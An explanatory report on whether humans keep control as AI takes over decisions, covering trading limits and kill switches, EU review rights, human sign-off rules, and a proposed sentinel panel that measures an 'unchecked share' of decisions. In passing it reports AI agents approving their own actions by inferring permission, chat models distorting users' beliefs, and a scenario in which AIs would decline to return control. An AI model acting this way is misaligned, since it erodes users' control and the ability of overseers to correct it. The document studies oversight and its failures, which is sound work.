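In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why such a loss might be permanent. The AIs would have to agree to return control, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Boudreaux suggests tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI's authority covers. Because people also override AI less often when it improves, override rates would need to be paired with tests of whether people catch deliberately inserted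 errors.

### When heavy use empowers people

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics fail to distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, for example, they might just be getting more done. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. He also writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it offers.

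The objection is a good reason not to treat adoption as a measure of lost control. An adoption survey would not distinguish a programmer who uses AI all day from a clerk who approves its every result. The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do and whether they can use it to carry out a particular intention. An artist with a clear picture in mind may find that prompting an image generator is more like choosing from a collection than making the picture. Interviews with users could help distinguish these cases, although people may not notice that they have lost influence.

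### Lost judgement in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* measures individual loss of judgement more directly, by examining 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill does not by itself make someone disempowered, because a person who navigates by satellite and has forgotten how to use the stars can still get where they want to go.

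A conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

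Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. It found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270). These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

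The results partly support the objection about heavy use. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, but under 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The study's definitions explain some of this gap. They cover people who hand over decisions involving their values, and they class help with technical tasks as harmless. They would probably exclude a programmer who approved code without reading it, although that is the loss of authority that matters most in the workplace.

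Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Customer satisfaction, which companies such as Klarna cite as evidence of quality, would therefore be a poor warning sign. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement. When Claude had distorted users' beliefs, ratings were still above average, and most of those users kept believing what it had told them.

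## Oversight rules and whether they kept humans in control

Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep people in charge in sectors that automated early. Trading rules require firms to limit what their trading programs can do and to have a way to stop them. EU law lets people demand human review of some automated decisions. Some translation rules require a qualified person to approve a text, and newer customer service laws let customers insist on speaking to a human. The evidence on whether such rules kept humans in control is best for trading, because regulators reconstruct trading accidents minute by minute.

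### Limits and stop switches

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted the market access rule for brokers that trade directly on American stock exchanges and similar venues. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker must block orders that would breach a preset financial limit for a customer or for the broker itself. It must also block orders that seem to have the wrong price or size, or to be accidental duplicates. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

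The rule allows manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand. If any electronic system helps execute an order, the checks must be automatic, because errors can multiply faster than people can react. The rule doesn't cover futures, so it would not have applied to the sale that set off the flash crash.

The rule is still in force, and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, covers it in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to FindKnowDo's summary of the report, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, some brokers still set unreasonable limits and fail to document their reasons.

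EU rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their waiting orders on every venue at once. If a program repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The trader and an independent risk team must both watch the trading live, with alerts within five seconds. Firms must also be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market, which is hard to guarantee if many firms do so at once, as in the flash crash.

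A firm cannot escape these rules by having a person approve each order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) classes trading as algorithmic if a program sets any feature of the order, even if a trader then has to authorise it. Using software only to pass orders to a venue does not count as algorithmic trading. The briefing is not binding, but its reading of the law is sensible, because a trader who approves a price that a program chose may have little real authority over it.

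### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with the market access rule, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left in its order router. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software without checking that Power Peg still worked.

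In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the software flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

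When trading began, the eighth server activated Power Peg for 212 small customer orders. Power Peg had no working count of what it had filled, so it kept buying and selling after the orders were complete. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise automatic alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones were coming from.

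Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so they began to malfunction too.

In 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule.

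Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time, but they did not know what was wrong and had no instruction to disconnect it before investigating. The rule's paperwork did not help. Knight reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied, but it mostly listed them and did not consider what would happen if the router itself failed. The annual certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

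Knight could have learned from an earlier accident. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether it needed a general safeguard against mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system therefore prepared to sell 58 million units of a share index, worth about $444 billion.

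The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000. That looked right to the trader, although other fields showed the true total.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed with one click. One of these was supposed to warn about the total value of the basket, but it showed only that the value could not be found. A second window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the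 trader clicked "OK".

| Control | What it did |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | Cancelled $248 billion |
| Warnings and final confirmation shown to the trader | Stopped nothing |
| Checks on entry to the trading program | Rejected $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Paused $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Stopped nothing |
| Trader's later check of a risk screen | Led to cancellation of the rest |

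Automatic controls stopped or paused about 94% of the mistaken basket. The trading program was designed to spread its sales over the day, which further limited the damage.

The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts, each about an order worth more than $25 million, and did not pass them on. As their own firm's order drove share prices down, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

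At 9:07 the trader looked at a different system, noticed that the firm's exposure was badly wrong, and found the mistake. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by more than 4%. The firm lost $48 million.

Two failures in setting the automatic limits made the accident worse. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the price move at which one control suspended trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed that setting for two years. London also had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The FCA found that such a block would have stopped the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and London added one eleven days after the accident.

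The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA on the case.

### What regulators now expect of limits

In 2024 ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in response to the sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's 2026 briefing, which draws on that review, does not count a block as hard if traders or their desk can override it. Soft blocks are only a recommendation, but ESMA wants them to take some effort to dismiss, such as entering the order again, and wants repeated ones to alert the monitoring staff. ESMA also wants firms to check the combined size of all the small orders a program sends against the original order, a kind of check that could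 have stopped Knight's router early.

According to the briefing, retraining a machine learning system can count as a material change that requires new tests, and firms should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large one. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, though the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. For AI trading, hard blocks may be more dependable than explanations, because a limit on order size works the same way whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced the order.

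### Review after a complaint

Under Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on users' complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. The article has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, with an exemption for small firms.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Companies may still make such decisions on the basis of a contract or a person's consent, but that person can then demand that a human review the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

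Courts have considered how much influence a person had on a decision, not just whether someone was nominally involved. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court was not convinced that Uber's staff had played more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts. That December the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. Both rulings make it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding an employee who approves everything.

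People can only complain about a decision if they know about it. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, criticised the European Commission in a post on X. An automated system that looked for child sexual exploitation flagged the post, and X hid his account from search suggestions without telling him (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). In January 2024 X told him that it had reviewed the restriction and lifted it.

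That July the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X should have given Mekić its reasons for the restriction. According to *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024), the court also awarded him damages, apparently the first under the DSA. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that in a related case the court ordered X to explain how its automated system had reached the decision or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, by BDK Advokati, reports that a court in Ghent similarly found that Meta had failed to disclose its automated decision-making to a user. These courts held the companies accountable for their decisions, but Mekić's restriction had ended months before the ruling.

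Large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 23 services. Auditors judged that the services failed 6% of the obligations they examined, down from 11% the year before. But complaint handling was among the areas with the most failures. In 43% of the reports, auditors found that a service had failed to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how they could challenge the decision.

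A good audit result is not strong evidence that people are in control. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists every obligation on which X's auditor had comments or could not reach an opinion, and complaint handling is not among them. Yet HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that processing times on X and TikTok were so uniform that they suggested large-scale automation, which the platforms had not labelled. For 14 other obligations, including dealing in good faith with outside dispute bodies, X's auditor examined only the design of the procedures because it saw no case in which X had needed them. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also notes that the first audit reports contained compliance standards that the platforms had defined themselves.

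Platforms reverse about three in ten of the decisions that users challenge, so complaints correct many errors. But neither the reversal figures nor the audits show whether the reviewer judges the post or confirms a second program's recommendation.

### Human sign-off on translations

American health providers that receive federal funds may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. The requirement took effect in July 2024 as part of an anti-discrimination regulation. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but not the translation requirement.

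The review takes place before a patient relies on the translation, so a good reviewer can prevent harm. A mistranslated dose on a discharge sheet might injure someone long before they could complain. But the rule sets no minimum time for the review and does not require providers to test whether reviewers find errors. A hospital that paid by the word would give its reviewers the same incentive to work quickly that commercial post-editors have. There seem to be no published figures on how often these reviewers make changes.

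Sworn translation is a much older form of oversight. In countries such as Spain, Germany and Poland, courts and public offices often accept a foreign birth certificate or contract only with a translation certified by an authorised translator. The translator's stamp identifies who is responsible for errors but not who or what wrote the first draft, and a translator who edits a machine's draft gives the same assurance as one who starts from scratch. The requirement protects readers well if translators check carefully for fear of losing their licence. It also preserves paid work for people, but it is weaker evidence that they choose the words.

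### A right to reach a person

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, took effect in December 2025. It bars large companies, and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, from relying only on automated systems, and gives customers the right to speak to a person. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so it is too early to know how well the law works. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers on request to a person in the United States.

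The DSA already contains a narrower version of this right. Article 12, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online services to let users choose a way of contacting them that does "not solely rely on automated tools". The Amsterdam court found that X had broken this rule too. KPMG reported that auditors generally found that the large services had a contact point, but some forms were hard to find and several services had periods when direct contact was unavailable.

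A customer with a right to speak to a human may still reach an agent who can't help, such as one with no power to grant a refund that the software has refused. A company could comply fully with that right while giving its agents less authority to make decisions every year. The law would protect customers' control better if it also required that the agent be able to change the software's decision.

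### Do human overseers catch errors?

Most of these rules assume that people can tell when a machine is wrong. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that the evidence does not support them, because people often cannot provide the oversight required. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and struggle to judge how accurate it is.

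Green also objects that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise justify, then blame the official who failed to correct its mistakes. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed kind of oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan.

Some overseers do better than this suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A program gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information,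 including what the caller had told them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review may therefore do less to improve accuracy as AI improves. People may still want it for other reasons, such as having someone who can make an exception.

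The Citigroup accident supports Green's first objection, because the trader and two monitoring teams could have stopped the sale but did not react to the warnings. But it also supports the reply that people can exercise control through limits that machines enforce. In 2013, someone in New York set a maximum value for baskets. The software there could then apply that limit to every basket, however tired or busy the trader was. This still counts as human control because people chose the limit and can change it.

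This reply has its own weaknesses. A limit can only prevent a harm that somebody foresaw and could express as a number, and it is easier to put a number on the value of an order than on whether a joke is hate speech. Limits also go out of date, as Citigroup's 15% setting did. And if a firm tightens or loosens its limits on the advice of another program, the question becomes who really sets the limits.

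### Stop, correct or answer

The table gives the strongest power each type of rule has preserved in practice. "Answer" means a person or company is responsible for the result but may not have been able to change it.

| Type of rule | Status in December 2026 | Power it preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits and kill switches | In force in the US and EU | Stop, where people set the limits well |
| Warnings and live monitoring | Monitoring required in the EU, soft blocks recommended | Stop, but unreliably and late |
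| Review after a complaint | In force in the EU | Correct, usually after the harm |
| Human sign-off | In force for US health providers; established for sworn translation | Answer; correct only if reviewers have time and skill |
| Right to a human | In force in Spain, with time to adapt; a bill in the US | Not yet tested |

Of the rules covered here, hard limits have the best record, but regulators have tested none of the others as thoroughly. No one has published an investigation of a mistranslated hospital form as detailed as the FCA's investigation of fifteen minutes of trading, so human sign-off may work better or much worse than it appears to.

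Other sectors could copy the trading rules more than they have. A company can cap the refunds its software may pay in an hour, and a platform can automatically pause a moderation system that suddenly closes ten times as many accounts as usual. Both measures work even if nobody notices the problem in time. People still have to set the limits in advance and be ready to investigate when the system stops, because Knight's technicians had the power to intervene and made matters worse when they did.

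## Designing a sentinel system for AI delegation

The early-automating sectors became possible sentinels because they happened to keep useful records. Anyone designing a warning system from scratch would start with the event it has to detect, then choose sectors, measures and checks that suit it. Nobody seems to have built such a system for AI delegation, though several existing trackers could supply parts of it.

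### Naming the event

"People lose control of the economy" is too vague to serve as the event a sentinel system warns about, because two observers could disagree about whether it had happened. The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model of coalitions is precise, but a warning at that point would be too late. They also recommend that organisations regularly test whether they could return decisions to people. A sentinel system should aim to detect a change while organisations can still do so.

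One candidate is a rise in what could be called the *unchecked share*, the share of consequential decisions in which a machine's wrong answer would stand. It depends on the share of decisions that machines make or propose (m), the share of those that people review (r), and the share of planted errors that the reviewers catch (c):

unchecked share = m × (1 − r × c)

Suppose machines make or propose 80% of an insurer's decisions, and people review half of those and catch 60% of the planted errors. The unchecked share is:

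0.80 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.60) = 0.56

The insurer could lower this figure without using less AI, by reviewing more cases or reviewing them better. The event might then be a rise of at least five percentage points in a year across the rest of the economy. The threshold is arbitrary, but fixing it lets anyone check whether the event happened. Displacement needs a separate event, such as a 5% fall in hours worked over a year.

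### Fast sectors and slow ones

Trading, translation, moderation and customer service all involve digital work and plentiful data, so a panel of only those four could not show whether a change would reach work without those features. The panel should also include sectors where the designers expect little change because the work requires a licence or mistakes are hard to undo. A change that appears only in the first four sectors may have a cause specific to them, while one that also appears in the added sectors probably has a more general cause.

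A single company, however advanced, makes a poor sentinel panel. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, suggest that their own employer could be a "leading indicator" for the economy. By August 2026, AI agents in interactive use there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. But Anthropic makes the agents and has rebuilt its work around them. Its experience is good evidence that such changes can happen, but much weaker evidence of when they will reach other workplaces, such as hospitals.

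### Choosing indicators and denominators

For jobs, the panel should track hours, pay and hiring, because layoff counts miss much of the displacement. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, again found few layoffs but reduced hiring.

For authority, the sentinel system should track the three parts of the unchecked share separately, along with the time people have for review. Wilmers and colleagues report that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If reading it all took more than a full working week, they couldn't finish, however diligent they were.

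Every indicator needs a fixed denominator. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, followed automation patterns. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the figure was about 50%. A tracker that switched from one to the other would record a change of about 27 percentage points even if usage stayed the same. Indicators also need a consistent unit of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks in its analysis. A panel should instead count finished pieces of work, such as one settled insurance claim, and weight them by their consequences.

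### Calibration and recorded predictions

Panel firms will probably be volunteers, so the designers also need a survey of randomly chosen firms, both in the panel's sectors and outside them. The survey should use the same definitions as the panel and run on a fixed schedule, because checking the panel only after an alarm would never reveal the changes it missed.

Before each round, the designers should publish what they would predict from each possible reading, and by when. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he put a 12-month limit on this judgement, and names two signals to watch: whether unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI starts to diverge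 from unemployment in other jobs, and whether human expertise starts to lose value in work with AI agents. The forecast would be easier to score with numbers, since a divergence could mean half a percentage point or five percentage points.

### Two alarms in an invented panel

Suppose a panel of 20 firms from each of six sectors reports unchecked shares every January, and a survey of randomly chosen firms follows in March. The designers picked panel firms that matched the first survey, so both start from the same figures. They have recorded that a rise of at least five points in the panel's average triggers an alarm, and that an alarm predicts a rise of at least five points in the unchecked share across the rest of the economy between that March's survey and the next. All the figures are percentages and are invented.

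| Sector | Expected pace | Start | Round 1, panel | Round 1, survey | Round 2, panel | Round 2, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Fast | 40 | 47 | 46 | 61 | 47 |
| Software development | Fast | 30 | 40 | 39 | 56 | 40 |
| Insurance claims | Medium | 25 | 32 | 33 | 45 | 34 |
| Accounting | Medium | 15 | 21 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| Hospital diagnosis | Slow | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Building inspection | Slow | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
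| *Average of the six* | | 19.5 | 25.5 | 25 | 33 | 26 |
| *Rest of the economy* | | 6 | – | 7 | – | 13 |

In round 1 the panel's average rises by six points, which triggers an alarm. The March survey shows nearly the same rise among randomly chosen firms, so the six sectors really have changed. A year later the rest of the economy has gone from 7% to 13%, as predicted.

In round 2 the panel rises by 7.5 points, but the survey shows a rise of only one point. Nearly all of the panel's increase comes from customer service, software and insurance. The designers learn that most panel firms in those sectors use the same supplier, whose latest update lets the software approve its own actions by default. Most other firms use different suppliers. The following March the rest of the economy stands at 14%, up one point, so the alarm was false.

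Such an update is quite plausible. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), a classifier now approves Claude Code's actions by default in interactive sessions, a job that used to fall to the user.

The panel's figures were accurate for its own firms in both rounds, and the false alarm was larger than the real change, so neither accuracy nor size would have distinguished them. The slow sectors' figures were a clue, because they changed in round 1 but not in round 2. But a real change might also begin in the fast sectors, so the survey was needed to confirm which change was real. If auditors classified 500 randomly chosen decisions per sector as checked or unchecked, the year's change in the average would have a margin of error of about two points, or more if decisions within a firm are similar. That would be precise enough to reject a rise of 7.5 points.

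One correct alarm out of two is very little evidence of how reliable the panel is. With one round a year, building a useful record could take decades. Running the same panel in many countries would be faster, but the results would not be independent if every country used the same few models. The designers would also have to record how people responded, because a warning that firms acted on could look like a false alarm.

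### What Stanford's trackers cover

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking of jobs already meets several of these requirements. Its monthly payroll dashboard includes slow-automating occupations for comparison, such as home health aides, where the youngest workers have gained the most jobs. The lab also has a separate tracker of economy-wide indicators, and it publishes the tracker's rules for grading evidence, which makes readings harder to reinterpret afterwards. However, that tracker is designed to detect explosive economic growth rather than AI delegation.

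The lab plans to expand and reweight its unrepresentative payroll sample. Neither tracker measures decision authority. The payroll dashboard uses Anthropic's figures to separate automation from assistance, so agreement between Stanford and Anthropic on that distinction would not be independent confirmation.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. A Claude model sorts a sample of conversations into five types. Two count as automation: directive use, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user asks for one edit and then another. The other three count as augmentation: working on a task together in several steps, checking the user's work, and learning. The difference is small, since asking Claude to make an email more casual is automation, while revising it with Claude is augmentation.

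The index has already produced something like a false alarm. In its *Economic primitives* edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the automated share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% that August, overtaking the augmented share, then fell to 45% by November. Anthropic concluded that the August spike had overstated the speed of an underlying trend towards automation, and suggested that new product features might explain the reversal. In February 2026 the augmented share was 53%, one point higher than in November, according to the trade site PPC Land. Anthropic had no outside survey to check the August figure against, so it could recognise the spike only by waiting for the next reading.

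In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions using Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, so the choice of product matters as well as the model.

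Anthropic's companion study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closest to measuring decision authority. It used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Experts delegated more than novices. Each expert prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice prompt, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. A rise in delegation could therefore mean that people are getting better at directing AI. The study does not test whether users would have noticed a bad decision by Claude, and it excludes automated runs.

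All of this evidence comes from one company's customers. Anthropic linked the June figures to a survey of about 9,700 users, of whom roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women. If a firm moves its most sensitive work to a rival's model, the index may show a fall in delegation even though the firm has only changed supplier.

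Outside researchers have begun to use the same data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), from a Stanford research group, classified about 250,000 conversations on a five-level scale of human agency. In nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction and Claude assisted, but more than half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The scale is a flawed measure of control because it defines most of its levels by how much human input the AI needs. If someone insists on approving every step of a task that Claude could finish alone, that person is in control, but the scale might rate the conversation as low in human agency.

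### What nobody measures

*Tracking AI Influence*, a volunteer dashboard, is the tracker that deals most directly with gradual disempowerment. It collects indicators and news about AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. Its introduction describes the danger in general terms, without a measurable event or a date, so nobody could check whether an alarm from the dashboard was right or wrong.

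None of these trackers tests whether people catch a machine's errors or could go back to making the decisions themselves. They also don't estimate what share of the economy's consequential decisions AI makes or shapes. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes such decisions and how much influence people keep. Payroll data and chat logs cannot supply these indicators. Researchers would need access to firms' records of decisions, and permission to plant errors to see whether people catch them.

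### Companies hold the data

AI companies hold much of the evidence about how people use AI, and may shape what others see of it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. The company might also prefer to show that AI destroys few jobs, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

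*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American digital rights group CDT, proposed three remedies. Users could donate their data, and companies could publish transparency reports or share data directly with researchers. Donors would be unrepresentative, and companies would write the reports themselves. Anthropic tried direct sharing in the spring of 2026, when it let three outside groups, including the Stanford one, design their own studies. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed it.

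This independence is real but limited. Researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could lead Claude to misclassify conversations, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check. They tested their wording on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic also chose who took part, and found the programme slow and expensive to run.

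A legal duty to report would be stronger, provided that an outside body defined the terms and auditors could inspect the underlying records. In the EU's moderation database, platforms interpret the labels for themselves, which makes their reports hard to compare. A sentinel system could also get much of its data from insurers and hospitals instead of AI companies, because they keep records of their own decisions.

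### Gaming the indicators

Once regulators or customers judge firms by an indicator, firms have a reason to improve the number without improving control. If the indicator is how often reviewers overrule the AI, a manager can raise it by telling them to change something trivial in every tenth case.

Counting requests for approval would be equally unsafe. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial AI agents in May and June 2026. Four at least sometimes asked users to approve actions. But Claude also approved some actions automatically, and when asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from the researchers' prompt. The researchers concluded that commercial agents were reducing users' actual control while keeping the appearance of it.

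Planted errors are harder to game if outsiders choose the errors and the timing. The designers can also publish only sector averages and avoid using individual firms' results to decide fines or contracts, so that firms gain little by cheating. However, the public could not then see which firms had the worst oversight. Regulators who want to punish those firms should run separate inspections, since a firm that expects punishment is unlikely to volunteer for the panel.

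### If every sector changes at once

A sentinel gives no lead time if general models change every sector together. The best evidence on how evenly AI spreads comes from places, not sectors. Anthropic compared Claude use per working-age person across American states in August and November 2025. In those three months, the typical state's distance from equal use, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrank to about 77% of its earlier size. At that rate, half of the gap would close in:

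ln 0.5 / ln 0.77 = 2.65 quarters

At that rate, the gap in use between states would halve in about eight months. It would take 17 years at Anthropic's benchmark rate for the important technologies of the twentieth century, at which the gap shrinks to 99% of its size each quarter. Allowing for uncertainty, Anthropic estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), using data up to February 2026, revised this to five to nine years. Use across countries had also become slightly more unequal. The spread therefore looks very fast by historical standards, but slow enough to give some places years of warning.

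Sectors might converge faster than states. In the June survey, people in very different occupations expected the share of their work that AI could do to rise by about the same amount over the next year. But in a study of labour market impacts, Anthropic estimated that language models could theoretically perform 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office work, while people used Claude for far fewer. If AI becomes capable in every sector at once but firms hand over decisions at different speeds, authority indicators would still give some warning.

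Even if sectors did not differ, a monthly panel would reveal a change sooner than a yearly survey, just as flu clinics report cases before deaths are counted. The slow sectors would show how much time remained before the change reached other work. If they move in the same round as the fast ones, as in round 1 of the invented panel, other work may soon follow. Firms should then respond to the alarm at once with cheap, reversible measures, such as extra reviewers, because waiting for the survey could use up much of the warning time.
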